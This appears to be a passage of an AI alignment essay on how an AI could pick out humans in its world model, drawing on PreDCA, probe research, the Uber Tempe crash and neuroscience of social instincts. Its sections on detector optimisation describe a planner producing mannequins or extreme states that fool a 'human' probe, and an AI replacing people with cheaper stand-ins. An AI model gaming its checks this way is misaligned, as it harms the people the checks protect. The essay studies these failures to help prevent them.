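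The successor to PreDCA, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls physicalist superimitation, relies mainly on this rule. The AI starts up in a room with one user. For each hypothesis, it finds all the agents and picks out the user, discarding the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one. It then infers the user's goals from the time before it began to influence them, and pursues those goals with its greater abilities. The designers must make sure that the room contains no other agents. Otherwise, Kosoy warns, they risk an AI version of *The Fly*, the film in which an insect gets into a scientist's teleportation machine.

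This avoids the question of what a human is, because the AI only needs to know who was in the room. That might be enough for an AI with one owner, but it does little to help a household robot notice a visitor asleep on the sofa. If the owner cares about visitors, the inferred utility function should reflect that, but the robot still has to find this visitor in its world model.

### What Kosoy thinks could go wrong

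One of Kosoy's main concerns about PreDCA is that nobody has a classifier for humans. Such a classifier could use an agent's intelligence score and computing power, a rough model of humans from neuroscience, and whatever is known about other AIs. Kosoy had no concrete plan for building it and thought it would need input from outside computer science. Scores like these might well distinguish a human from an agent that can simulate whole worlds, but are much less likely to distinguish a small child from a chimpanzee. So the classifier looks more promising as a filter against simulators than as a way to decide whose wishes count.

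Kosoy also conjectures that the filter might be unnecessary. If the AI and its user start from similar beliefs and observe each other closely, they should reach similar conclusions, so the user ought to believe any simulation hypothesis that convinces the AI. The conjecture is unproven, and it could fail if a simulator can fool the AI with a crude imitation of the user that the user would not recognize as themselves. Kosoy suggests letting the detector accept crude imitations as agents, but that would make false positives more likely.

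The definition of a precursor may have other flaws. Kosoy points out that once the AI is confident it has identified the right people, it will defer to them only as far as their inferred utility functions require. This makes any error in recognition more serious, since the people the AI has overlooked may have no way to correct it.

### Programs that should not run

The biggest objection to the theory itself was to its monotonicity principle, which prevented an agent from ever wanting a program not to run. In the kettle example, the principle arises because the smaller set {(1, 0)} also meets both conditions of the bridge transform when the kettle is on and the true pair is (1, 0). Bob's output has only one possible value in that set, so the universe runs his program too. The transform can therefore show that a program is running but never that it isn't. Kosoy and Appel's reason for this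 was that a finer description of the universe, below the level of quantum fields, might always reveal something that depends on Bob.

An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case. If it would rather Bob's program didn't run, then the worst case is that the program runs whatever the agent does, so the preference can't affect its decisions. Kosoy and Appel therefore required that running more programs never makes things worse. Such an AI could not prefer a universe without a person in agony to one with that person in it, and it would have to treat the end of everything as the worst possible outcome. Kosoy and Appel acknowledged that humans seem to have preferences that break this rule, and discussed several explanations without settling on one.

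*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) removes the restriction, using mathematics that Ogren credits to Kosoy. A new "conservative" bridge transform keeps, roughly, only the largest sets that meet the conditions. When the kettle is on, that leaves {(1, 0), (1, 1)}, and the hypothesis now implies that Bob's program isn't running. An AI can then try to bring about a universe that doesn't run a certain program.

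A drawback of the conservative transform is that a more specific hypothesis can introduce a possibility that a vaguer one excluded, which never happens with the original transform. Suppose a universe has one program and a single possible physical state. If the hypothesis leaves the program's output completely open, then under the conservative transform nothing physical depends on the output, so the program doesn't count as running. If the hypothesis fixes the output at 1, the program counts as running. In a detector of people, this could produce a confident false negative, where the AI rules out a person only because its hypothesis is too vague.

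According to Ogren, the biggest remaining gap is the lack of a learning theory, which would show that an agent of this kind can learn what it needs to know. Progress is slow partly because few people work on it. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy describes a team of two, herself and Appel, who work mainly on the general theory of how agents learn. They tried to raise money to hire a third researcher but received none. Superimitation is one possible application of the theory. In 2023 Kosoy described it as an informal model, which would have to become a rigorous toy model and then a realistic one before anyone could build it.

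### Trying it on a neural network

Gillen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Goals in the World Model*, stripped PreDCA down to what they saw as its core and adapted it to a neural network. They assumed an AI like EfficientZero, a game-playing system that learns a world model and searches it for good moves. Their version serves a single person, the operator, and has four parts:

1. A world model learns only to predict observations.
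2. An "Agentometer" looks for agents in the world model, and an operator recognizer picks out the operator. Together they estimate the operator's policy, meaning what she would do in any situation.
3. A "Utiliscope" turns this estimate into probabilities for her possible utility functions, which assign values to sequences of latent states.
4. Once those probabilities are good enough, a search procedure looks for actions that lead to sequences she would value.

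The Utiliscope infers goals by Bayes' rule, using Kosoy's measure. The probability of a utility function *U* is proportional to 2^(*g* − *K*(*U*)), so each extra bit of intelligence, *g*, doubles the probability and each extra bit of complexity, *K*(*U*), halves it.

Gillen and colleagues expect this to handle human irrationality, because a slightly lower intelligence score should explain a lapse better than a complicated exception in the goal. Suppose the operator tries to eat healthily but has a biscuit every day at four. "Eat healthily" takes 50 bits to describe and gives her an intelligence score of 80, while "eat healthily, except for a biscuit at four" takes 65 bits and gives her 90. The simpler goal is favored by 2^30 to 2^25, or 32 to 1. But a regular lapse keeps adding evidence for the exception, while the exception's description stays the same length. Another ten bits of evidence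 from the biscuits would make the exception 32 times as likely as the simpler goal. The method therefore handles occasional mistakes better than habits, which it can treat as part of the operator's goal even when she wishes she could break them. Gillen and colleagues say the balance between intelligence and simplicity would need tuning on simpler test agents.

They also programmed a small example with a few possible goals, policies and environments. The agent had a clear boundary with its environment, so the example tested how to infer goals but not how to find a person inside a network.

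They list many objections themselves. The Agentometer might rate chess programs, thermometers or evolution as having simpler goals than humans and pursuing them more intelligently, so the operator recognizer would have to be very reliable. They point out that PreDCA's restriction to precursors would make recognition easier. That restriction would not exclude evolution, though, if evolution counts as an agent. Another problem is that the Utiliscope measures simplicity in the world model's terms. "Ann is comfortable" is short in English but might be very long as a statement about latent states, and some bizarre goal might be shorter.

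They were also unsure which situations to use when comparing the operator with random policies. If the comparison starts from the present and she is about to die, every policy does about equally badly, so she hardly looks like an agent, like the person trapped under a wardrobe. A comparison that starts from the beginning of her life is hard to define. Averaging over all possible environments, with simple ones weighted most heavily, favours agents that do well in tiny, unrealistic worlds.

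By the end of the project, all three researchers had become more doubtful. Gillen now thought the main problem was inner misalignment, where a learned part of the AI pursues a goal of its own. One colleague doubted that systems like EfficientZero would lead to human-level AI at all, and the other wanted more experiments and considered the choice of priors a big issue. Gillen and the first colleague agreed that the key difficulty was identifying an agent, or even just a computation, in the world model and swapping in a different policy. The bridge transform does this in theory, but it starts from a hypothesis that already relates programs to physical facts. They could not say, even in principle, how to identify all the programs running in a neural network.

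A commenter suggested a shortcut: if engineers had a tool that could find sets of preferences in the network, they could watch which set becomes active while the AI talks to the operator or looks at footage of her. This experiment, which engineers might run with probes, would replace the operator recognizer. They would have to repeat it in many settings, because a conversation with the operator could also activate the preferences of anyone she mentions. The commenter added that if a much more capable AI stopped representing the operator as an agent, the Agentometer would fail as well.

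## Locating the concept of a human inside a trained network

Engineers can use examples to look for one concept at a time in a neural network, even if they cannot list every program running in it. To find "human", they might record the activity in a robot's network at 1,000 moments when someone was in the room and 1,000 when nobody was, then look for a pattern that separates the two sets.

The simplest tool is a linear probe. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes it as a linear classifier that engineers train on the activity of one layer, leaving the network itself unchanged. If *z* is the list of numbers in that layer, the probe calculates

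*P*(person) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*z* + *b*)),

where *w* gives each number a weight and *b* sets the threshold. Suppose the layer has three numbers, and training settles on *w* = (2, −1, 0) and *b* = −1. For the activity (1.5, 0.5, 4), the sum is 3 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 1.5, so the probability of a person is 0.82.

The concept of a human doesn't need its own number in the network, because a probe can add several numbers together. For example, if a model mixes a woman's position with her dog's across two numbers, a probe can recover the woman's position by adding the two numbers and dividing by √2.

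Engineers can also search without labels by training a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a large dictionary of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time. The engineers then check which features switch on when a person appears.

Either way, researchers then change the activity and see what happens. They can push *z* in the direction of *w*, set a feature to zero, or copy activity from one situation into another. If a robot in an empty corridor then slows down as though someone were ahead, the network probably uses that pattern to represent people. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) proposes repairing a driving model in the same way, by switching off a feature that wrongly affects how the model scores possible routes.

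Early experiments on the board game Othello showed that a probe's success can depend on how researchers define the feature they are looking for. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), linear probes did badly at reading from a game-playing network whether each square was empty, black or white, while more complex probes got the error down to 1.7%. Linear probes later succeeded when researchers used them to identify whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A robot's model might likewise have no simple direction for "human" but a clear one for things that will step out of the robot's way.

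### What a good score leaves open

A probe for humans can score well by detecting something merely correlated with people. *Represented but misread* (2026) comes close to testing such a probe. It used probes on a language model's activity to classify whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries. The probes could separate human from AI writing in texts they had not been trained on, but the cues were specific to each collection. Most were ordinary differences in vocabulary and style, which a classifier could also find directly in the text. A probe that recognizes human users in one chat service might therefore fail in another.

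When the researchers asked the models directly who had written a text, the answers did not reflect what the probes could detect. Several models tended to rate the human texts as more AI-like than the AI-written ones.

More elaborate readers can extract much more than a yes or no. *CoSToM* (2026) records a language model's activity as it processes a dialogue and inserts that activity into a second copy of the model, which then answers questions about the speakers' beliefs, desires and intentions. But a reader that can produce fluent answers may also add information of its own, and it is then hard to tell which of the two networks an answer came from. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) calls this the attribution problem.

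A low probe score is no more conclusive than a high one, as the Othello probes showed. The best check on a high score is to choose negative examples that differ from the positive ones only in lacking a person. If the 1,000 empty rooms were all dark, for example, the probe may have learned to detect lights instead of people.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

An AI that helps people also needs to represent their beliefs, including false ones. In the standard test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes research from 2024 in which separate probes recovered a character's belief and the true state of the world from two small language models. The representation of the true state was fairly stable, but the representation of the belief shifted with irrelevant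 changes in wording. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that many parts of a video-language model also encoded a character's belief accurately, though only in a very simple two-dimensional grid world.

Do such probes find something specific to minds? Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared three kinds of prompt:

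- **Belief:** a character looks away, or keeps watching, while an object moves.
- **Photograph:** a photograph does or doesn't go out of date when an object moves.
- **Code:** a Python program changes a list after creating a second one from it. Writing `b = a.copy()` preserves the old values in `b`, while `b = a` just gives the same list another name.

The experiments mainly used Qwen2.5-14B, which has 1,920 attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. Each experiment copied one head's output from the first prompt in a matched pair into the second and measured how much the answer shifted. Largely the same heads mattered for beliefs, photographs and code. The correlation between the heads' effects was 0.90 for beliefs and code, 0.85 for photographs and code, and 0.76 for beliefs and photographs. These heads detected that something no longer matched the world,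 and a later group of heads then retrieved the old or the new location.

Sahin and colleagues also changed the activity of 22 of the heads that respond to false beliefs by adding the average difference between out-of-date and up-to-date cases. In the belief stories, the difference calculated from photographs shifted the log-odds between the two answers by 23.2, compared with 20.9 for the difference calculated from belief stories and 15.6 for the one from Python. Shuffling the differences among the heads produced a shift of less than 1. Transfer was weaker in other directions. For example, the belief difference had only 36% as much effect on code as the difference calculated from code itself.

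A probe trained only on the Sally story could therefore seem to detect minds but also respond to an old photograph. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has machinery specific to beliefs. They note that one human brain region responds much more strongly to false beliefs than to photographs with the same content.

### People in models that drive

There is less evidence about models that learn from video or control machines. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) found relatively little research of this kind in robotics. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) presents a model trained on a million hours of internet video, but good performance on tasks does not reveal which concepts such a model encodes, as *Probing the Latent World* points out. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) tried to change a video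 model as well as read it, but studied concepts in physics. Much of the work closest to locating the concept of a human is about driving.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, tested features in a model that plans a car's path from a single front camera. They used an image editor to add pedestrians to street scenes, without changing the car's past motion or its intended route, and recorded which features responded. They repeated this after adding stop signs and after turning green traffic lights red. Then they amplified each of the most responsive features and checked whether the model planned to brake harder.

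The effect on braking went in the expected direction in 61% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The correlation between a feature's response to the edited image and its effect on braking was 0.17, so the response accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the effect. Both figures combine results for pedestrians, lights and signs. A feature that responds to all three might represent any reason to stop, which is useful in a car but too broad for a robot that has to look after people.

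Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, searched three driving world models for features that pick out cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights. People were not among the targets. Even for these large or distinctive objects, the best methods had an average F1 score of about 0.35. (F1 combines how much of the marked area is correct with how much of the object it covers, and a perfect match scores 1.)

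In one simulated scene, a driving model was about to hit a truck. Tao and colleagues strengthened a pattern of its internal activity associated with the backs of cars, and the model slowed down and avoided the collision. But they had searched for a change that worked in that same scene, and the change was about ten times as large as the activity they added it to. A change that large might alter the model's plan regardless of what the pattern normally represents.

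In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that driving models use what they represent about others, though again the evidence concerns vehicles. They trained probes to read from three models where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. They compared these with probes trained on the raw input, to check whether the probes were computing the answer themselves. They then altered a model's internal representation of one vehicle so that the probe would place that vehicle somewhere else. The model's plan for its own car, which they read with another probe, changed in 36 of 59 cases for the first model, 37 of 58 for the second and 40 of 64 for the third.

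Two other results are less encouraging. In two of the models, the vehicle about to cause a collision stood out clearly in the probe's readings only in the last second or so. When Jeon and colleagues removed all the other vehicles, the models left the road more often, although an empty road should be easier to drive on. The models were apparently using other traffic as a cue for something else, perhaps where the road was. A model could similarly represent pedestrians as markers of the pavement's edge.

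### A pedestrian the car never recognized

Finding the concept of a human in a system doesn't guarantee that the concept will work. On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Engineers had built the concept of a pedestrian into the car's software, so nobody had to search for it. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".

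According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, but never labelled her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
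| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted where an object would go from its past positions and from a typical goal for its label, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the woman's label changed, the software ignored her past positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software predicted it would stay where it was. As a result, the software kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane, while she was walking across the road towards the car's lane.

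The car still had time to stop 2.6 seconds before impact. It was travelling at 44.6 mph, about 50 metres from where it would hit her, and needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. By 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software finally predicted that she would be in the car's way, the car could no longer stop in time. The software then waited another second before braking, a delay Uber had added to guard against false alarms. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down, and the car was going at about 39 mph when it hit the woman.

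The correct label might not have been enough to predict her path. The software didn't give pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk, so it would have had to label her as a pedestrian continuously and measure her speed. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators had occasionally encountered people crossing like this.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when the object's label changes. A household robot could likewise track a moving object and avoid it before identifying it.

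### When the examples run out

The woman in Tempe was an unusual example of a familiar kind, but some future cases may be unlike anything in the training data. One example is an emulated mind, a program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain. Every person in today's recordings has both a human body and a human mind, so a probe for either would fit the data equally well. The two probes would give different results for an emulation, and for a human body controlled by a computer. Engineers could add labelled examples of such cases, but they would first have to decide how to label them. People with heavily altered bodies or brains would raise the same problem to varying degrees.

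A probe for a concept can also stop working when the AI learns a new model. Its weights *w* apply to particular numbers in a particular layer, and retraining can rearrange those numbers, as with the unknown rotation in LeJEPA. If the new model still represents people, engineers can easily fix this by showing it the old examples and training a new probe.

Locating the concept of a human is harder if the new model divides up the world differently. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers an AI whose utility function assigns values to the states of its old model, and which then adopts a model with different states. He suggests looking for a probabilistic translation between the two sets of states that makes the models' predictions agree as closely as possible. The AI can then value a new state by averaging the values of the old states it translates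 to, weighted by their probabilities. If "person present" was worth 1 and "nobody present" 0, a new state that translates to "person present" with probability 0.7 would be worth 0.7.

This translation lets the AI carry its goals across to the new model without human help, but it matches states by how they behave. If the old model could not distinguish a person from a very lifelike robot, the translation cannot add that distinction. The AI would have to learn it from another source, at a point when its designers might assume that its concept of a person was settled.

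Designers could instead try to keep the concept in place during training. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) adds a probe's error to the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × probe error.

The network then learns to predict well and to keep certain variables easy to read, with λ setting the balance. The variables in that experiment were simple ones, such as the angle and speed of a player in a small simulated game. For "human", the designers would need reliable labels every time they retrained the model. (Animals seem to get some of theirs from crude innate detectors.)

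Using labels to locate the concept brings back the problem described in the essay "The Pointers Problem". If human values depend on latent variables in our own minds, then pointing an AI at what we value requires finding what those variables correspond to in the AI's model and in the world. A label records only what a labeller concluded. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training images show mannequins so lifelike that the labellers marked them as people. A probe that tracked real people would agree with 99% of the labels, while one that tracked what looks like a person to a labeller would agree with all of them, so training would favour the second probe. Collecting more labels in the same way wouldn't help, because they would contain the same kind of mistake.

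### Searching for whatever satisfies the detector

An AI that optimizes for its detector's output might produce mannequins that the detector classifies as people, and the more options it considers, the more such errors it will find. Suppose a probe wrongly detects a happy person in one situation in a million. A planner that considers ten million situations will find about ten of these errors. If one of them is easier to bring about than making a real person happy, the planner will choose it.

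With a linear probe, the error can be extreme because the score, *w*·*z* + *b*, has no upper limit. Ordinary people might score between 1 and 4, but a planner rewarded for higher scores would choose a strange state that scores 40 over any of them. The highest-scoring "human" is whatever state lies furthest along *w*, which may be unlike anything anyone has seen. Classifiers for signs of life have a similar weakness.

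The designers could cap the score, or count something as a person only if its internal representation is close to those of known people. A cap removes the reward for extreme states but leaves the ordinary false positives. Requiring closeness removes more of the strange states but also excludes unusual people, possibly including a woman pushing a bicycle. If the designers also use the probe to train the network, training can change the internal activity until the probe detects people who aren't there. The designers should therefore keep at least one detector out of training as a check.

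### Would a capable AI share our concept?

These problems would be milder if "human" were a natural abstraction, meaning a concept that almost any capable system would learn because it is useful for describing the world. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks most human concepts are probably like this. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he describes this as the view that our concepts have a faithful and reasonably short translation into those of a powerful AI. Engineers might then find "human" in the AI's model and expect it to still identify humans correctly in new situations.

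Wentworth gives a probability of about 10 to 20% to the opposite view, which he attributes to Yudkowsky, that AIs will have alien concepts where it matters most. In that case, an AI that wanted to keep humans around might replace us with something that fits its own concept of "humans" and uses fewer resources. Probes would at best find rough correlates of our concept, and these correlates would fail under pressure.

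Yudkowsky's reply was more qualified. He expects an AI's concepts to overlap with ours when they serve only to predict the natural world, as "electron" does. He expects less overlap in concepts about what one can do with things, and least in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is one example, since an AI that never experiences effort may have no matching concept. He thinks human values are heavily reflective too.

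In the discussion that followed, one commenter listed "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that are not reflective. Another objected to "marriage", because after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say the couple had never been married, while other people would say they had. "Human" seems to be partly like "apple" and partly like "marriage". It is about as useful as "apple" for predicting what will happen in a kitchen, and any good model of the kitchen will probably have something close to it. But whether an emulation of Ann counts as human is more like the question about the annulled marriage. An AI can predict everything the emulation will do without deciding whether it is human.

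Another commenter argued that a model that predicts people well will probably represent their goals explicitly, because treating people as pursuing goals makes prediction efficient. This seems likely, and it would help engineers who can read the model. But as the commenter said, it gives the AI no reason to adopt those goals. Yudkowsky doubts that current training methods can reliably aim an AI at a chosen concept even when a good translation exists, and he guessed that this was his larger disagreement with Wentworth. Wentworth answered that they probably agree, since he doesn't expect such training to work either.

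The experiments so far don't settle the dispute. The shared mechanism for false beliefs, old photographs and copied lists is a tidy concept people can understand, which supports Wentworth. But it doesn't match the concept of "belief", because it also covers photographs and lists, and this is the kind of mismatch that worries Yudkowsky. Language models learn from human writing, so they are more likely than most systems to pick up human concepts. Models trained only on video or on a robot's own experience would be a harder test. Researchers could train several of them on different data, fit a "human" probe to each with the same ordinary examples, and see whether the probes agree about someone in a diving suit, a lifelike mannequin and a woman wheeling a bicycle across a dark road.

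## How animal brains recognize their own kind

The human brain also has an unlabelled world model. Most of what an adult knows about other people is stored as patterns in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. These patterns form through experience, so evolution could not label them in advance. Yet the thought of a friend in pain upsets most people, even when they cannot see or hear the friend. If researchers knew how the brain connects the thought to the feeling, they might be able to build a similar connection into an AI.

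### Can genes find a learned concept?

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that genes face the same ontology identification problem as an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The argument runs as follows:

1. The cortex probably starts out with random connections and learns its concepts during life.
2. A concept such as "death" or "my family" therefore forms at no predictable place in the brain.
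3. Genes can connect a circuit only to something whose place they can predict.
4. So genes can't build a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death or family.

Genes can build circuits that respond to the senses, because the nerve cells leading from the eye are in predictable places. These circuits could include a detector for cute faces. Turner concludes that genes shape people's values indirectly, through fairly simple reward circuits and the settings of the learning process.

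Step 2 is open to question because human brains have similar layouts, so the concept of a person might always form in about the same position relative to the areas that detect edges and shapes. Turner answers that the brains of people born blind divide up their functions very differently. A circuit wired to the usual position would miss a blind person's concept of a person, and blind people would then lack any concern for others that depended on the circuit, yet they care about others as much as anyone does.

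In 2020 Ratan Murty and colleagues scanned the brains of people born blind while they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects. Faces produced a distinctive response in roughly the region that responds to faces in sighted people. The position of this region evidently doesn't depend on sight, though having a region that responds to faces is much less than having a concept of a person.

Another reply to Turner doesn't require a concept to be at a fixed position in the brain. Suppose the genome encoded a handful of pictures of trees. Once the brain had developed, a search could find whichever neuron responded most strongly to them. In practice, genes would store compact conditions that the right concept has to meet, rather than pictures. Engineers fit a probe in much the same way, and the method tolerates differences between people. Two cultures may disagree about ghosts, for example, but in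 both of them the concept of death fits the observation that a dead lion can't attack anyone. The commenter who proposed this expected it to work for humans but not necessarily for a far more capable AI with stranger concepts.

Turner thought such a search was possible in theory but unlikely in practice, and once put the chance that genes can access several mental events of this kind at only 3%. In 2024 Turner raised the figure to 30% because of a new way to train neural networks. Normally, each training example can adjust the whole network. *Gradient Routing* (2024) multiplies the adjustments by a mask, usually of ones and zeros, so that chosen examples change only a chosen region. Engineers could let video frames that contain a person adjust only one block of a robot's network, then look for the concept of a person there. It is unknown whether brains do anything similar.

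### Byrnes's hypothesis

Steven Byrnes, whom Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes as a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed a way for genes to target the brain's concept of a person without specifying in advance where it will form. He described the proposal in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and revised it for a preprint in May 2026.

The hypothesis divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out almost blank. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has genetically specified wiring and supplies drives such as hunger. It has to react to very specific thoughts. For example, hearing that Xiu finds you cute feels quite different from hearing that Fang does, although both thoughts consist of the same kinds of data.

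Byrnes's explanation has five parts:

1. **Crude detectors.** Circuits in the brainstem respond to simple patterns that usually come from people, such as faces, a human gait and voices.
2. **A flag.** These detectors turn on a signal in the steering subsystem, which Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. A conspecific is another member of the same species.
3. **Learned predictors.** Circuits mainly in the striatum and amygdala learn which patterns in the cortex tend to accompany the flag. They can then turn it on themselves, so it also responds to a letter from a friend or a memory of one.
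4. **Control of attention and learning.** When a detector fires, it pulls attention to whatever set it off, and the predictors learn only from what the brain is currently perceiving. Otherwise, someone who was daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appeared might learn to be frightened of Taylor Swift.
5. **Reading feelings.** Some predictors learn from a person's own body which patterns in the cortex go with stress, pain or pleasure. When the flag comes on, it briefly cuts off attention to the person's own body. For a fraction of a second, any feeling represented in the cortex is likely to be the other person's, and the predictors respond to it as they would to the person's own.

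For example, suppose your boss, Zoe, is a tyrant. One predictor learns that the sight of Zoe means stress for you. Another, which has learned only from your own bodily feelings, responds when Zoe seems stressed. The steering subsystem can therefore receive both signals and keep them separate. It can't learn what Zoe is looking at or thinking this way, because it has no built-in signal for things like saxophones.

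The pause in learning keeps thoughts about an absent person from undoing what the predictor learned in her presence. Suppose the predictor's output for the thought of Ann starts at 0, and each lesson halves its error. After five visits, the output is 0.97. You then think about her five times while she is away, and no detector fires. If learning continued, each thought would count as evidence that Ann isn't a person, and the output would fall to 0.03 instead of staying at 0.97. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes suggests that this is partly why most people don't gradually learn to betray their absent friends.

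Byrnes then uses these parts to explain compassion and spite. As a rough formula,

reward = *c* × *a* × *f* × *p*,

where *c* is 1 if the flag is on and 0 if it is off, *a* is how important the encounter feels, *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and *p* is how pleased the other person seems. A friend's pain gives a negative reward, so people want to relieve it. An enemy's pain gives a positive one.

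### How sure Byrnes is

Byrnes calls the first three parts "rock-solid" and feels "pretty good" about two newer ones, the control of attention and the reading of feelings. Byrnes considers the compassion circuit "much more new and speculative" and oversimplified at best. Many of the anatomical details are guesses. Byrnes would look for the flag in the medial preoptic hypothalamus by tracing where the brainstem's face detector sends its signals. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says the hypotheses still need experimental data, especially maps of the brain's wiring.

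The speculative parts are also hard to test on people. When a reader proposed several psychological experiments, Byrnes replied that either outcome would be easy to explain. The hypothesis's fit with everyday experience is therefore only weak evidence for it.

Beren Millidge offered a simpler explanation in 2023, arguing that empathy needs no special machinery. A brain that has learned to dislike its own pain will also dislike the thought of someone else's, because the two thoughts are similar. *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes's reply, points out that brains easily learn different feelings about similar things, such as tofu and feta. Someone else's stubbed toe doesn't hurt you, so ordinary learning should soon teach your brain to react differently to the two kinds of pain. This objection seems right about lasting empathy, but it doesn't show that Byrnes's machinery is what preserves it.

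### What chicks and babies respond to

Experiments with chicks provide evidence for crude innate detectors, independent of Byrnes. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) hatched chicks in darkness and then showed them moving points of light. In some displays the points marked the joints of a walking hen, while in others they moved at random or as a rigid object. The chicks, which had never seen anything move, tended to approach the walking pattern, but they had no preference for a hen over a cat. The detector seems to pick out the way vertebrates move, which is good enough for finding a mother hen on a farm, where she is usually the nearest moving animal.

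Newborn humans respond similarly to faces. Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975) tested 40 babies with a median age of nine minutes. They moved head-shaped boards in an arc in front of each baby, and the babies turned further to follow a board with a simple drawing of a face than one with the same features scrambled or a blank outline. Johnson and colleagues (1991) also found that babies in their first hour followed faces further with their eyes, and that this preference faded in the second month. They interpreted the change as a crude early system giving way to a learned one. The early system may be very crude, since later experiments found that newborns also prefer scrambled faces with most of the features in the upper half.

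Imprinting shows how an innate detector can train a learned one. Soon after hatching, ducklings and goslings learn to follow a particular moving object, normally their mother. Eckhard Hess tested mallard ducklings with a moving decoy and found the strongest effect 13 to 16 hours after hatching. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes sketches a mechanism for goslings. During the critical period, a crude detector for mother-like objects trains a predictor, which then permanently stops learning. Goslings without a mother will imprint on boots or boxes, as expected if the detector is crude. Byrnes says he has not read this literature deeply.

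Experiments on chicks' brains support the general design. In the 1980s Gabriel Horn and colleagues let chicks imprint on either a red box or a stuffed junglefowl, and damaged a small region of the forebrain in some of them. The damage largely abolished the preference for the box but affected the preference for the fowl much less. So the brain seems to store what it has learned about a parent separately from an innate preference for things shaped like one. The innate preference is broad, since a stuffed duck or polecat attracted chicks about as well as a hen.

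Animals may largely learn which others count as their own kind. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues (2014) gave rats the chance to free another rat from a trap. The rats freed strangers of their own strain but not of an unfamiliar one. White rats raised from birth with a black-caped strain freed black-caped strangers but not white ones. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a robot to treat humans as its own kind. The experiment is weak evidence that rats read each other's feelings because, as Byrnes says, they might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

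These studies make the first part of the hypothesis very plausible and show that learning can build on it. None of them tests whether a flag briefly stops a person from attending to their own body, the step an AI would need to read feelings.

### Seeing people who aren't there

Crude detectors for living things sometimes respond to objects that aren't alive. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel (1944) showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened and closed, then asked them to write down what happened. Only one described the film in almost purely geometrical terms. Nearly all the others described living things, usually people who chased, fought or hid from one another.

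People see intentions in nature as well. Jackson and colleagues (2023) analysed written accounts of 114 societies and found supernatural explanations more common for natural events, such as storms and disease, than for social ones, such as murder and war. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie had suggested in the 1990s that evolution favours this kind of error, because a false alarm usually does much less harm than failing to notice a real agent. That explains why people might detect agents too easily, but not why they go on believing in a storm god long after they have had time to check.

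Dolls and puppies prompt care rather than fear. Glocker and colleagues (2009) altered photographs of babies and found that adults felt more inclined to look after those with rounder faces and larger eyes. Many puppies and dolls share these features. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes counts concern for the suffering of teddy bears as a false positive. Another example is Google engineer Blake Lemoine's attempt to help the company's chatbot LaMDA. A chatbot has no face or gait, so if Byrnes is right, the learned predictors must have turned on the flag from text alone.

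### Failing to see people who are

The same machinery can withhold sympathy from real people. Byrnes lists five ways this can happen, and each corresponds to a term in the formula for compassion:

| What goes wrong | Effect |
|---|---|
| Not thinking about the person at all | The flag stays off |
| Thinking about them, but as an automaton or a deformity | The flag stays off |
| Seeing them as an enemy | *f* is negative, so their suffering feels good |
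| Seeing them as unimportant | *a* is small, so their suffering hardly registers |
| Wrongly believing that they are fine | *p* is too high |

Only the second is a failure to recognize a human. Someone who enjoys an enemy's humiliation has recognized the enemy as a person, so a better detector would not help.

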